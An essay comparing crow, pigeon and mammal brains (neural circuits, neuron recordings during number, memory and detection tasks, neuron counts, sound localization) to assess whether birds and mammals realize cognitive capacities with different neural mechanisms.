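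If anything, the similarity between the circuits is more informative if they evolved separately. Sungsu Kim counts only traits that evolved independently, so birds would be a poor test of multiple realizability if they and mammals inherited the circuits from a common ancestor, as Karten proposed. If the circuits converged, birds and mammals had some freedom to evolve different ways of processing sights and sounds but arrived at similar ones. Their freedom was limited, though, because both started with the same regions of the pallium and the same types of inhibitory neuron.

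In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a co-author of the study of development, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do similar work but develop very differently. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the circuits, because the adult wings also have different working surfaces, feathers in birds and skin stretched between the fingers in bats. Two circuits whose neurons merely formed in a different order would be more like two identical watches whose parts were assembled in a different order.

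Zaremba and colleagues compared two regions of the chicken forebrain, the nidopallium and hyperpallium, which develop from separate parts of the embryo. Young neurons in the two regions are easy to tell apart, but several types of adult neuron are practically indistinguishable between them. The researchers also compared which stretches of DNA were open for use. They found 12,595 stretches whose openness differed between cell types, but none that differed significantly between neurons of the same type in the two regions. It would be strange to call two such neurons different realizers just because they began in different places.

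Rueda-Alaña and colleagues used a simulation to test whether different schedules could lead to similar activity. They built one model network for the mouse and one for the chick, adding neurons in the order and at the rates they had inferred for each species. With similar connection strengths, both networks could amplify activity enough for it to sustain itself, and they then produced similar spontaneous activity. The result shows that the schedule need not matter. But the neurons within and between regions were connected at random, so the simulation can't show whether a specific difference, such as the link to the striatum, affects how an animal sees.

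The differences between adult excitatory neurons are harder to dismiss than differences in their development. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that "You can build the same circuits from different cell types", which sounds like multiple realization, but whether it is depends on what the differing genes do. If they change how a neuron responds to its inputs, and this contributes to sight, the difference could be relevant. If they are only traces of the cell's ancestry, they matter no more than the colour of a corkscrew. A list of active genes cannot show which is the case, but Rueda-Alaña and colleagues cite evidence that neurons in the bird and mammal circuits have similar electrical properties, which favours Polger and Shapiro.

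On present evidence, it is reasonable to treat the sensory circuits of birds and mammals as one kind of realizer until someone shows that the extra feedback or the link to the striatum contributes to seeing or hearing. The case for different realizers is stronger for capacities such as planning, because the areas that serve them in birds lack the columns and layers of the neocortex. But neurons in areas with different anatomy could process information in the same way, and researchers can find out only by recording the neurons' activity while the animals perform a task.

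## Do neurons in crows and monkeys do the same work during the same tasks?

Birds and mammals differ most in the parts of the pallium that serve planning and other higher abilities, so these parts are a good place to look for different realizers. In birds, researchers have concentrated on the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), at the back of the forebrain, which they usually compare with the mammalian prefrontal cortex, at the front. They make this comparison because both areas receive highly processed information from all the senses, send signals to areas that prepare movements, and are influenced by dopamine (Nieder, 2017, *Evolution of cognitive and neural solutions enabling numerosity judgements*). But the NCL lacks the prefrontal cortex's connections with the hippocampus, and some anatomists think it is more closely related to the amygdala and its neighbours.

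To find out what neurons in these areas do, researchers insert fine electrodes that pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. They sort the spikes by shape to tell neurons apart, and count how often each neuron fires at each stage of a task. A neuron is tuned to a feature, such as the number of dots on a screen, if its firing rate depends on that feature. The main crow experiments each used two birds and recorded a few hundred neurons. That is enough to show that a crow's brain can work in a certain way, but not to show how much crows vary.

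### Neurons tuned to number

Ditz and Nieder (2015), in *Neurons selective to the number of visual items*, trained two crows to match numbers. Each crow saw one to five dots for 0.8 seconds, then a blank circle for a second, then another set of dots, which it had to peck only if the number was the same. The crows were right in 74% and 78% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In some displays the total area of the dots or their combined circumference stayed the same whatever their number, so the birds could not rely on how much of the screen the dots filled.

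Of 499 neurons in the NCL, 98 were tuned to number. Each had a preferred number and fired less the further the number shown was from it. When the crows made mistakes, firing for the preferred number fell to 71% of its usual level. Nieder's group had found much the same in macaques doing an almost identical task. About 20–30% of the neurons they recorded in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and part of the parietal lobe were tuned to number, and these also fired less when the monkeys made mistakes.

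The two species also make similar mistakes. Both follow Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference an animal can detect is a fixed fraction of the quantity it starts from. If the fraction is 0.5, an animal can just tell 6 dots from 4, but needs 12 to tell them from 8. These pairs are equally far apart on a logarithmic scale, since log 6 − log 4 = log 12 − log 8. Nieder gives fractions of 0.47 and 0.51 for the two crows and 0.47 to 0.60 for four monkeys. (The crows' fractions rose above 1 in a later test with widely spaced numbers up to 30, perhaps because it did not require them to be precise.)

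The neurons' tuning fits this pattern. It is broader for larger numbers and more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one. The difference between the scales was small in the crows, where a bell curve fitted the tuning with an average r² of 0.78 on the logarithmic scale and 0.75 on the linear one.

Some of the similarity between the neurons follows from the similarity in behaviour. If a crow relies on these neurons and is worse at telling large numbers apart, the neurons must also be less precise for large numbers. But the same behaviour could have come from neurons that have no preferred number and fire more as the number of dots rises. Researchers therefore made a real discovery about the brains of crows and monkeys when they found that both have neurons with preferred numbers.

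Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues (2018), in *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity*, found such neurons in crows that had never learned to judge number, so training does not explain them either. The neurons do not occur throughout the brain. Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder (2018), in *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, found hardly any in the hippocampus of crows that had plenty in the NCL.

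However, birds may extract number at a different stage. In monkeys, the parietal lobe seems to extract it first and then pass the result to the prefrontal cortex. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe signals about number in the entopallium, where visual information from the thalamus enters the pigeon's DVR. If these signals arise there, pigeons extract number earlier in the visual pathway than monkeys appear to.

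### The limits of working memory

Working memory holds information for a few seconds while an animal uses it. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, estimated that crows can hold about four items, much like monkeys. Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021), in *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, then recorded 362 neurons in the NCL of two crows doing a task designed for macaques. The crow saw two to five coloured squares for 0.8 seconds. The squares disappeared for one second, then reappeared with one colour changed, and the crow had to peck the changed square.

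The crows were right in 96% of trials when one square was on the side of the screen where the change occurred, 78% when there were two and 58% when there were three. Squares on the other side made little difference, as in monkeys. The neurons showed the same pattern. Adding a second square on the same side roughly halved the information their firing carried about the first square's colour, but adding one on the other side did not.

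Hahn and colleagues explain the loss by divisive normalization, in which the activity of a pool of neurons scales down each neuron's response. A second square adds to a neuron's input but also to the pool's activity, so the neuron's response to both squares is close to the average of its responses to each alone. For example, a neuron might fire 20 times a second for a red square in the position it responds to most, 10 times for a blue square there, and 12 times for a green square elsewhere. Adding the green square would change the rate for red from 20 to 16 and the rate for blue from 10 to 11. The difference between red and blue would shrink from 10 to 5, making it harder to tell from the neuron's firing which colour was shown.

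This can be tested. If R₁ and R₂ are the responses to each square alone and R₁₂ is the response to both, averaging means that

R₁₂ − R₁ = ½(R₂ − R₁)

A graph of the left side of the equation against the difference in brackets should have a slope of 0.5. Among neurons that distinguished the colours when there was one square on that side of the display, the slope was 0.47 while the squares were visible and 0.50 during the delay.

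Hahn and colleagues call the effect of extra items in crows "virtually identical" to that in monkeys. The shared computation also occurs in the visual areas of monkeys and in fruit flies, so it is not specific to working memory. It may explain why memory is limited, but not how crows or monkeys remember a colour after the square has gone.

The match between crows and monkeys is less clear on this question. Classic studies of the prefrontal cortex, and some earlier studies of the NCL, found neurons that kept firing throughout the delay, but Hahn and colleagues found no such neurons. Most of the neurons they studied carried information only briefly, and different neurons did so at different times. In monkeys, rhythmic activity across the layers of the cortex also seems to help maintain memories. When Hahn and colleagues wrote, nobody had studied its counterpart in the NCL, which has no layers.

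The task also affects what the neurons signal. Hahn and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar task in which monkeys' prefrontal neurons signalled location but carried almost no information about colour. *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows*, a 2025 study, used a cue to show two crows which position to attend to. Of 356 neurons in the NCL, 29% responded only to the cue's position, 4% only to colour and 23% to both. Neurons can therefore differ more between two tasks in one species than between two species on the same task, which is a good reason to give both species the same task.

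### Neurons that match what the crow reports

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, looked for neurons whose firing depends on whether a crow notices something. In half the trials a grey shape appeared for 0.3 seconds, sometimes so faint that the birds detected it only about half the time. After 2.5 seconds a coloured square appeared. Red meant the crow should nod if it had seen the shape and keep still if it had not, while blue meant the reverse. The crow couldn't prepare its movement before it saw the square, so any earlier difference in firing could not be due to that preparation.

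At first, the neurons' firing depended mainly on how bright the shape was, but later it predicted what the crow would report, even when the brightness was the same. Nieder (2021), in *Consciousness without cortex*, compares this with a study of monkeys. Faint stimuli activated the monkeys' visual areas whether or not the monkeys noticed them, but strongly activated the prefrontal cortex only when the monkeys noticed them.

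In *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, Wagener and Nieder later reanalysed the 480 neurons. They first picked out those that fired differently when a shape was clearly visible than when there was none, then checked which of these also matched the crow's report when the shape was faint. "Yes" neurons fired more when the crow reported a shape, and "no" neurons fired more when it reported none.

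| When the neuron was selective | Distinguished a clear shape from none | Also matched the report | "Yes" neurons | "No" neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the time of the shape | 155 | 21 | 3 | 17 |
| During the delay | 165 | 47 | 19 | 28 |

One neuron fitted neither type. About eight neurons in each row would pass the statistical threshold by chance, so the result for the delay is much stronger than the other. Previously, only monkeys and humans were known to have neurons that actively signal absence, so it was unclear whether such neurons required a neocortex.

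The neurons' activity only roughly predicted the crow's answer. If we compare a trial in which the crow said "yes" to a faint shape with one in which it said "no", a typical "yes" neuron would have fired more during the delay in the "yes" trial about 64% of the time, where 50% is chance. This figure is probably too high, because Wagener and Nieder had selected neurons that did well on these same trials. A fairer test compares trials with no shape in which the crow wrongly said "yes" with those in which it rightly said "no", because the wrong answers weren't used to select the neurons. There, the figure was 54% for "yes" neurons and 56% for "no" neurons, only slightly above chance.

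Critics also dispute whether the experiment concerns consciousness. *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* objects that the crows made a perceptual decision about whether a shape was there and did not report an experience. Mallatt and Feinberg say the experiment impressed them more than any other evidence that birds and mammals share consciousness. The objection seems right, since a device with no experiences could learn to signal whether it had detected a shape. But detecting faint stimuli and keeping the result in mind is a cognitive capacity, and the comparison with monkeys holds for it whether or not crows are conscious.

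### Timing and fast decisions

Newer experiments extend the comparison to other abilities, such as estimating time. In 2025, Johnston, Kirschhock and Nieder reported tuned neurons in the NCL of two crows that had learned to wait at least 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds before responding (*A neuronal correlate for time interval estimation in the crow's telencephalon*).

In October 2026, researchers described how two crows judged whether dots were drifting left or right while other dots moved at random. Primates seem to make such decisions by accumulating evidence for each direction until the evidence for one reaches a threshold, and a model of this process also fits the crows' choices. According to The Transmitter's *Crows have brains 'in the fast lane'* (2026), the crows decided accurately in about half the time primates need. If the same process runs faster in crows, Polger and Shapiro could compare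 the difference to that between a fast watch and a slow one.

Bassi (2026) writes in *Crows Can Make Decisions Based on Visual Information at Lightning Speed* that the study suggests crows and primates have similar decision-making circuitry. The recordings can show a similar process, but not how the neurons behind it are connected.

### Place cells in birds that store food

The hippocampus is a useful contrast because birds and mammals inherited it from their common ancestor. In rats and mice, many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Payne and colleagues reported in 2021 that tufted titmice, which hide food and remember many of the hiding places, have place cells too. The titmice also had sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of synchronized activity that researchers link to memory storage in rodents.

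Place cells are also arranged similarly in birds and rodents. *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus* reports that they become less common from the front of the bird hippocampus to the back, and that rodents have a similar gradient from top to bottom. It interprets this similarity as a sign that the mechanism is ancestral. If so, birds and rodents inherited the same realizer of spatial memory, and place cells don't support the case for multiple realization.

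Bird species do differ, however. Zebra finches, which do not store food, have fewer place cells than titmice, and the finches' place cells carry less information about location. *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation* reports that only 7.5% of the pigeon neurons that responded to location were true place cells, though researchers may have recorded too little from the layers where most place cells are. Pigeons are excellent navigators, so if they have few place cells, they may rely on other kinds of neuron for much of their navigation.

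In chickadees, which also store food, the same neurons can do more than mark the bird's position. The Transmitter's *Gazing at a location from afar activates place cells in chickadees* describes neurons that respond when the bird only looks at a place, and others whose firing predicts where it will look next. When a chickadee hides a seed, its hippocampus also produces a sparse pattern of firing specific to that store, which researchers call a barcode. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus*, published in January 2026, models a circuit that could produce such patterns and use them to store memories, but this doesn't show that birds have that circuit. Barcodes could be part of how jays remember individual food stores.

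### One function in two anatomies, or one neural kind?

Defenders of multiple realization can point out that crows and monkeys judge number, remember colours and detect faint shapes using brain areas that have different architectures and develop from different parts of the embryonic pallium. On this reading, each function has two anatomical realizers.

Critics can answer that brains should be compared by how they work, not by their anatomy. Polger and Shapiro compare them this way, so they could say that the same kind of realizer underlies number judgement in crows and monkeys, namely a population of neurons, each responding most strongly to a particular number.

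One weakness of this answer is that "firing tuned to three" describes activity by what sets it off, much as a functionalist would, and units in artificial networks can develop the same tuning. To identify a distinctively neural kind, the critic must add something about how neurons produce the tuning, and recordings of firing provide little evidence about that. Nieder warns that different neural mechanisms can underlie similar behaviour, and different circuits can likewise produce similar firing.

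Two simple circuits, for example, would each make a neuron respond most strongly to three dots. In one, cells that become active at three or more dots excite the neuron, and cells that become active at four or more inhibit it. Three dots excite the neuron, but at four the inhibition cancels the excitation. In the other, the neuron's input is only slightly stronger for three dots, and neurons with similar preferences excite one another until this small bias becomes a clear peak. An electrode next to the neuron could record the same tuning in both cases.

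Perturbation experiments, in which researchers alter neural activity and observe the effect, could tell the circuits apart. Blocking inhibition in the first would make the neuron fire for four and five dots as well as three. Blocking the excitation between similar neurons in the second would flatten the peak but leave it at three. If crow and monkey neurons responded differently to the same intervention, that would be evidence that they produce the tuning in relevantly different ways. Similar responses would make the case for a single realizer much stronger.

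Perturbing the tuned neurons would also show whether they contribute to the animal's choices. They fire less when the crow makes an error, but distraction could cause both the weaker firing and the error. Researchers could stimulate neurons that respond most to four while a crow looks at three dots. If the crow then tended to choose four dots as the match, the neurons would be part of what realizes its judgement of number. If its choices did not change, the resemblance to monkeys might lie in neurons that the judgement does not depend on.

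## Is the number of neurons what clever birds and mammals share?

Some researchers explain the abilities of clever birds by how many neurons they have. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's, so brain size doesn't easily explain the raven's performance. The number of neurons in the pallium may explain it better, because birds have far more of these neurons for the size of their brains than mammals do. An identity theorist might welcome this explanation, since a large number of pallial neurons would be a physical property that crows and apes share despite their different anatomy.

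### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Many researchers now count neurons with the isotropic fractionator, a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. The researchers cut the brain into regions and grind up each one in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus. A dye makes the nuclei glow, and shaking the liquid spreads them evenly, so a tiny sample represents the whole. An antibody then marks the nuclei that came from neurons.

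Suppose a region yields 20 millilitres of liquid, and samples of 0.0001 millilitres contain 150 nuclei on average. The region then had 150 × 20 / 0.0001 = 30 million cells. If the antibody marks 200 of 500 nuclei, 40% of the cells were neurons, or 12 million.

In stereology, the older method, researchers count cells at sampled points in thin slices of tissue. It works well with enough samples, but Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* that whale brains had been sampled far too sparsely. A 2007 study estimated that the minke whale's cortex has 12.8 billion neurons, after counting at most 215 neurons per brain. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues dissolved half of one whale's brain, doubled their neuron count and got 3.2 billion.

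The whale also shows why it matters which number we use. Its brain weighed 2.7 kilograms, about twice as much as a human's, and had 57 billion neurons, but 94% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Packing density, the number of neurons per gram of tissue, is a separate measure and can be high even in a tiny brain with few neurons in total.

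### Twice the neurons in the same mass

Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species for *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). Parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The pallium also held a larger share of their neurons. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) puts this share at 55% in parrots and 61% in songbirds, compared with about 19% for the cortex of primates. As a result, a macaw has more pallial neurons than a macaque, although its brain is about the size of a walnut and the macaque's about the size of a lemon, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016).

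Apes still have more pallial neurons than any crow. The table compares a raven with a chimpanzee, using neuron counts from Güntürkün and colleagues and brain volumes from *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016). A cubic centimetre of brain weighs about 1.036 grams.

| | Raven | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 14.5 cm³ | 368.4 cm³ |
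| Approximate brain mass | 15 g | 382 g |
| Pallial neurons | 1.2 billion | 7.4 billion |
| Pallial neurons per gram of brain | 80 million | 19 million |

The chimpanzee's brain is 25 times as heavy as the raven's but has only six times as many pallial neurons. The last row reflects both the tighter packing of the raven's neurons and the larger share of them in its pallium.

Neurons use a lot of energy, so it was unclear how a small bird could support so many. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues injected ten pigeons with a radioactive substance resembling glucose and tracked it in their brains with a scanner. They combined the results with the 2016 counts and found that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian one. This difference is striking because *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* had found nearly the same use per neuron in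 six mammal species. In Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*, von Eugen says the smaller size of bird neurons can't be the only explanation. Birds' warmer bodies may let their neurons work faster, or their brains may be organized so that neurons can exchange signals more easily.

If the result also holds for crows and parrots, it would help to explain how their brains can sustain so many neurons. It also raises a doubt about comparing neuron counts between birds and mammals. The comparison is fair if a bird neuron does the same work as a mammal's with less glucose, but if it uses less because it does less, a billion bird neurons would do less than a billion monkey neurons. Glucose measurements alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

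### Brain size and the transparent cylinder

The best-known attempt to link brains to behaviour across many species concerned brain size, not the number of neurons. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes two tests of resisting an impulse that Evan MacLean and colleagues gave to 567 animals from 36 species in 2014. In one, an animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in at the end. The experimenters then used a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to reach in at the end again instead of reaching straight for the food and bumping into the side. In the other, the animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it to another. Absolute brain volume predicted success best.

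Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none were from the genus that includes ravens and crows. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder test to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, with ten trials for each bird. They compared the results with MacLean's.

| Species | Correct trials | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 cm³ |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 cm³ |
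| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 cm³ |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 cm³ |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 cm³ |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 cm³ |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 cm³ |

Jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. Brain size is a poor guide to scores when we compare birds with mammals, although it still predicted them among the ten bird species in the combined data (p < 0.001).

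Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that neuron numbers might explain the results better, and in 2017 Herculano-Houzel reported that scores on this test rise with the number of pallial neurons across birds and primates. But Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, point out that her analysis did not correct for how closely the species are related. Apes, for example, inherited large numbers of neurons from a common ancestor, along with much else that could help them on the test, so four ape species that do well are not four independent pieces of evidence.

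Correcting for how closely species are related can change the results considerably. *Self-control has a social role in primates* notes that when MacLean and colleagues made this correction, brain size predicted inhibition in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not in other mammals (p = 0.71).

The cylinder test is also a doubtful measure. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about transparent objects, whereas Kabadayi's birds had experience with such objects from a young age. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that cats could match apes and crows when the cylinder was large but did worse when it was small, so a species' rank depends partly on the cylinder's size. Ravens and chimpanzees both scored perfectly, so the test could not have shown any advantage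 from the chimpanzee's extra six billion neurons.

### Innovation in wild birds

Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that linked cognition to neuron numbers using both measured counts and statistics that account for how closely species are related. That study, published in 2022, examined innovation by wild birds. The researchers had neuron counts for 111 species and a database of more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating a new food or using a new feeding technique. They left out owls, because people rarely see what owls do at night, and analysed the other 99 species.

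Birdwatchers are more likely to report innovations in species that are widespread, live in cities or attract a lot of research. The analysis adjusted for these factors and for whether a species migrates or lives on islands. Species with more pallial neurons still innovated more. The number of neurons in the pallium predicted innovation better than the number in the brainstem, which plays a less direct part in cognition. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, probably because neurons are most densely packed in small brains, which have fewer of them.

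The relation to pallial neurons also held after the researchers adjusted for body mass. This adjustment matters because Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass explains 60% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among birds and about 80% among mammals. Even ravens and humans have roughly the number expected for their body size and taxonomic group. Part of any difference in neuron number may therefore reflect the demands of a larger body.

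Innovation is only one kind of clever behaviour. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports laboratory tests of 203 birds from 15 species of passerine, the order that includes songbirds. Species that were better at reaching hidden food had larger brains and innovated more in the wild. But brain size was unrelated to self-control, to learning which cue signals food, and to relearning when the cues were switched. The study measured brain size rather than the number of neurons, but its findings make it less likely that the 2022 result reflects a general intelligence that rises with the number of neurons.

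Neither study compared birds with mammals, and as of late 2025 no study had done so with measured neuron counts, several kinds of task and a correction for relatedness. Comparisons within a species avoid some of the problems, but Caspar and colleagues call the results equivocal. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and do better on some tests, whereas laboratory mice with more neurons do not do better.

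Even a strong correlation between neuron number and cleverness would not show whether the neurons themselves made the difference. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that may be necessary for complex cognition in birds and that evolved separately in birds and mammals: a large number of pallial neurons, an area comparable to the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to such areas, and similar neural activity during working memory. If clever species tend to have all four, a correlation between cleverness and any one of them will partly reflect the other three.

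### Similar abilities with very different numbers

Güntürkün and colleagues compared birds and primates on five abilities that researchers had tested in similar ways. Pigeons have about 70 million pallial neurons, a seventeenth as many as ravens and roughly a hundredth as many as chimpanzees. Crows and their relatives matched apes on all five abilities. Pigeons fell short on recognizing themselves in a mirror and on tracking hidden objects, but matched primates on the other three: short-term memory, judging number, and telling written words from nonsense.

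In one of the number experiments, pigeons learned to peck displays of a few items in ascending order. They could then order larger numbers they had not been trained on, and did this as well as monkeys do. In the experiment on words, pigeons learned to distinguish four-letter English words from strings such as "TOCT", and then classified new words correctly. Like monkeys, they more often mistook a nonsense string for a word when it closely resembled one, which suggests a common process.

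The pigeons needed much more training than the monkeys on the number task. Pigeons also find it harder to transfer what they have learned to new stimuli or longer delays. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that neuron number poorly predicts whether an animal can acquire an ability, but better predicts how quickly it learns and how flexibly it applies a rule. This seems reasonable, although three groups of animals are too few to establish a trend.

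Honeybees make the objection stronger, since a bee's whole brain has fewer than a million neurons. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* describes a review by Lind and colleagues of experiments in which an animal sees a sample, waits, and then has to pick the matching item. Lind and colleagues found no evidence that mammals, birds and bees differ in performance. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported that bees trained to match smells could apply the rule to colours. A raven's pallium has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a bee's brain, so matching a remembered sample can't require a billion neurons. But bees might do it by a simpler process than ravens, and the task may not require ravens' most impressive abilities.

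Whales and elephants have enormous brains but don't clearly outperform apes. The minke whale's brain is far heavier than a human's, but its cortex has only 3.2 billion neurons, compared with 7.4 billion in chimpanzees and about 16 billion in humans. An elephant's cortex is twice the size of a human's but also has fewer neurons. The number of pallial neurons therefore gives a more plausible ranking than brain mass. But if researchers prefer this measure because it puts humans first, the ranking can't also count as evidence for the measure.

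Whales used to be a serious counterexample to the claim that the number of pallial neurons determines ability, because stereological estimates put pilot whales at more than 37 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' count has weakened that objection, and Caspar and colleagues have withdrawn their own argument from whales. However, the new count comes from a single minke whale, and the figure of about 3 billion for pilot whales is a prediction from the brains of related land mammals. Researchers also can't give minke whales the tests they give macaques, so they can't yet compare the whales' neuron count with their abilities.

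### A common physical factor or a common resource?

If better studies showed that the number of pallial neurons predicts performance equally well in birds and mammals, an identity theorist would have a physical measure that applies to both groups and is related to their abilities. But the number could not be the brain state that the theory identifies with a mental state. A raven has about 1.2 billion pallial neurons whether it is hungry, asleep or remembering where it hid some food. Because the number stays the same while the raven's mental states change, it can't be identical to any of them.

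The number of neurons is also a poor candidate for what a lasting capacity is. Ravens have working memory and can also recognize places, which are different capacities. If having 1.2 billion pallial neurons were identical to each capacity, the two capacities would be identical to each other. Capacities such as short-term memory also occur in animals with very different numbers of neurons, such as pigeons and monkeys.

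Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, compare measures such as neuron number to the size of an engine. Engine size may predict how fast a car accelerates, but it explains little about how engines work, and it becomes less useful as the vehicles get more varied. They also doubt that intelligence is a single thing that neuron number could predict, since it can't be measured directly, as acceleration can. The comparison is persuasive as a point about explanation. Of two engines of the same size, one can run on petrol and the other on diesel, and two brains with the same number of neurons could likewise work in relevantly different ways.

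A functionalist can accept that neuron number matters, because any system that stores many items or compares many options needs enough parts to do it, whatever the parts are and however they are connected. Two restaurants may each need ten cooks to serve a hundred people a night, but this doesn't show that their kitchens are organized in the same way.

A difference in number also doesn't show that two animals have different realizers. The chimpanzee has six times as many pallial neurons as the raven, but it might just have more copies of the same circuits. Polger and Shapiro could treat this as variation within one kind. Faster signals might also make up for fewer neurons, just as one difference offsets another in Aizawa's example of the wires.

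The neuron count would be more useful to an identity theorist as part of a fuller description. For example, the higher abilities of both birds and mammals may be built from many copies of their basic sensory circuit. The shared realizer would then be a large number of neurons connected in a particular way, and one capacity would differ from another mainly in how its neurons are connected.

Researchers can examine the role of neuron number by comparing pigeons with crows, whose forebrains have the same general layout but very different numbers of neurons. If Güntürkün and colleagues are right, the larger number mainly helps crows learn faster and transfer rules more easily. Researchers could also compare a macaw with a macaque, whose pallial neuron numbers are much closer but whose higher brain areas have different layouts. If the two learned and transferred new rules equally well, neuron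 number would seem to limit performance in both layouts. It would then be a good measure of resources, but researchers would still need recordings and perturbation experiments to find out whether the two animals use those resources in the same way.

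## Do species compute the same sensory quantity with different circuits?

Sensory systems are a good place to look for different realizers because researchers can often state exactly what a circuit has to compute, such as the direction an edge is moving. They have also traced some of these circuits cell by cell, which nobody has done for planning. Distantly related species often compute the same quantity, but whether they do so "in the same way" depends on what that phrase means.

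### What a system computes, how, and with what parts

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to analyse a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it follows. The implementational level covers its physical parts. An adding machine, for example, may represent numbers in decimal or binary, and may be built from gears or transistors.

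Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, emphasize why a system computes what it does, which depends on the world outside the brain. Their example is a brainstem circuit that receives signals about how fast the eyes are moving and has to produce signals about where they should point. Eyes that turn at 100 degrees per second for a tenth of a second end up 10 degrees away. Position is the integral of velocity, so the circuit has to integrate its input. The same is true of any animal that moves its eyes, so two species could share this goal and nothing else. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, knowing what a system achieves usually leaves open which of many procedures it uses.

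"The same computation" can therefore mean the same goal or the same procedure. The difference matters to functionalists as well as their critics, because Putnam's table of internal states describes something close to a procedure. If two species reached the same goal by different procedures, that would be a problem for his early functionalism too.

It is less clear whether a wiring diagram describes an algorithm or its physical realization. Bechtel and Shagrir put patterns of organization at the algorithmic level, because one pattern can have the same effect when it is built from very different parts. For example, two components that inhibit each other can form a switch that stays on after its input has weakened. Polger and Shapiro, by contrast, treat the shared circuit of birds and mammals as a physical realizer. So if species share a wiring pattern but not the kinds of cell that make it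 up, both defenders and critics of multiple realizability can cite the pattern as support.

### When a sound reaches each ear

A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. If the ears are a distance d apart and a distant source lies at an angle θ from straight ahead, the delay is roughly

Δt = d sin θ / c

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. Take a source 30 degrees to the right. For a person whose ears are 18 centimetres apart, the delay is 0.18 × 0.5 / 343 seconds, or about 262 microseconds (millionths of a second). For a barn owl, with about 5 centimetres between its ears, it is 73 microseconds. (Real delays are somewhat longer, because the sound has to bend around the head.) A nerve impulse lasts about a thousand microseconds, so both animals have to measure something much briefer than the signals they measure it with.

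In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how the brain could locate a sound from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In his model, axons from the two ears run towards each other past a row of neurons, and each neuron fires most when signals from both ears reach it together. A neuron far along the axon from the right ear receives that ear's signal late, so it responds best when the sound reached the right ear first. The position of the most active neuron in the row indicates where the sound came from.

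Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found such an arrangement in the barn owl's brainstem in the 1980s. The axons act as delay lines. If signals travel along them at 4 metres per second, an extra 0.29 millimetres of axon adds the 73 microseconds needed for the source at 30 degrees.

Mammals also have brainstem neurons that detect coincident signals from the two ears, but in small mammals the row of delays seems to be missing. David McAlpine and colleagues reported in 2001 that neurons in the guinea pig's midbrain tend to respond most strongly to a delay of about an eighth of a cycle of the sound they are tuned to. For a 500-hertz tone this is 250 microseconds, about twice the longest delay that a gerbil's head can produce. A gerbil neuron that responded this way would never reach its peak in nature, and its firing would rise as a sound moved further to one side. The animal could locate the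 sound by comparing the total activity of two large populations of neurons, one on each side of the brain, without any neuron representing a particular direction.

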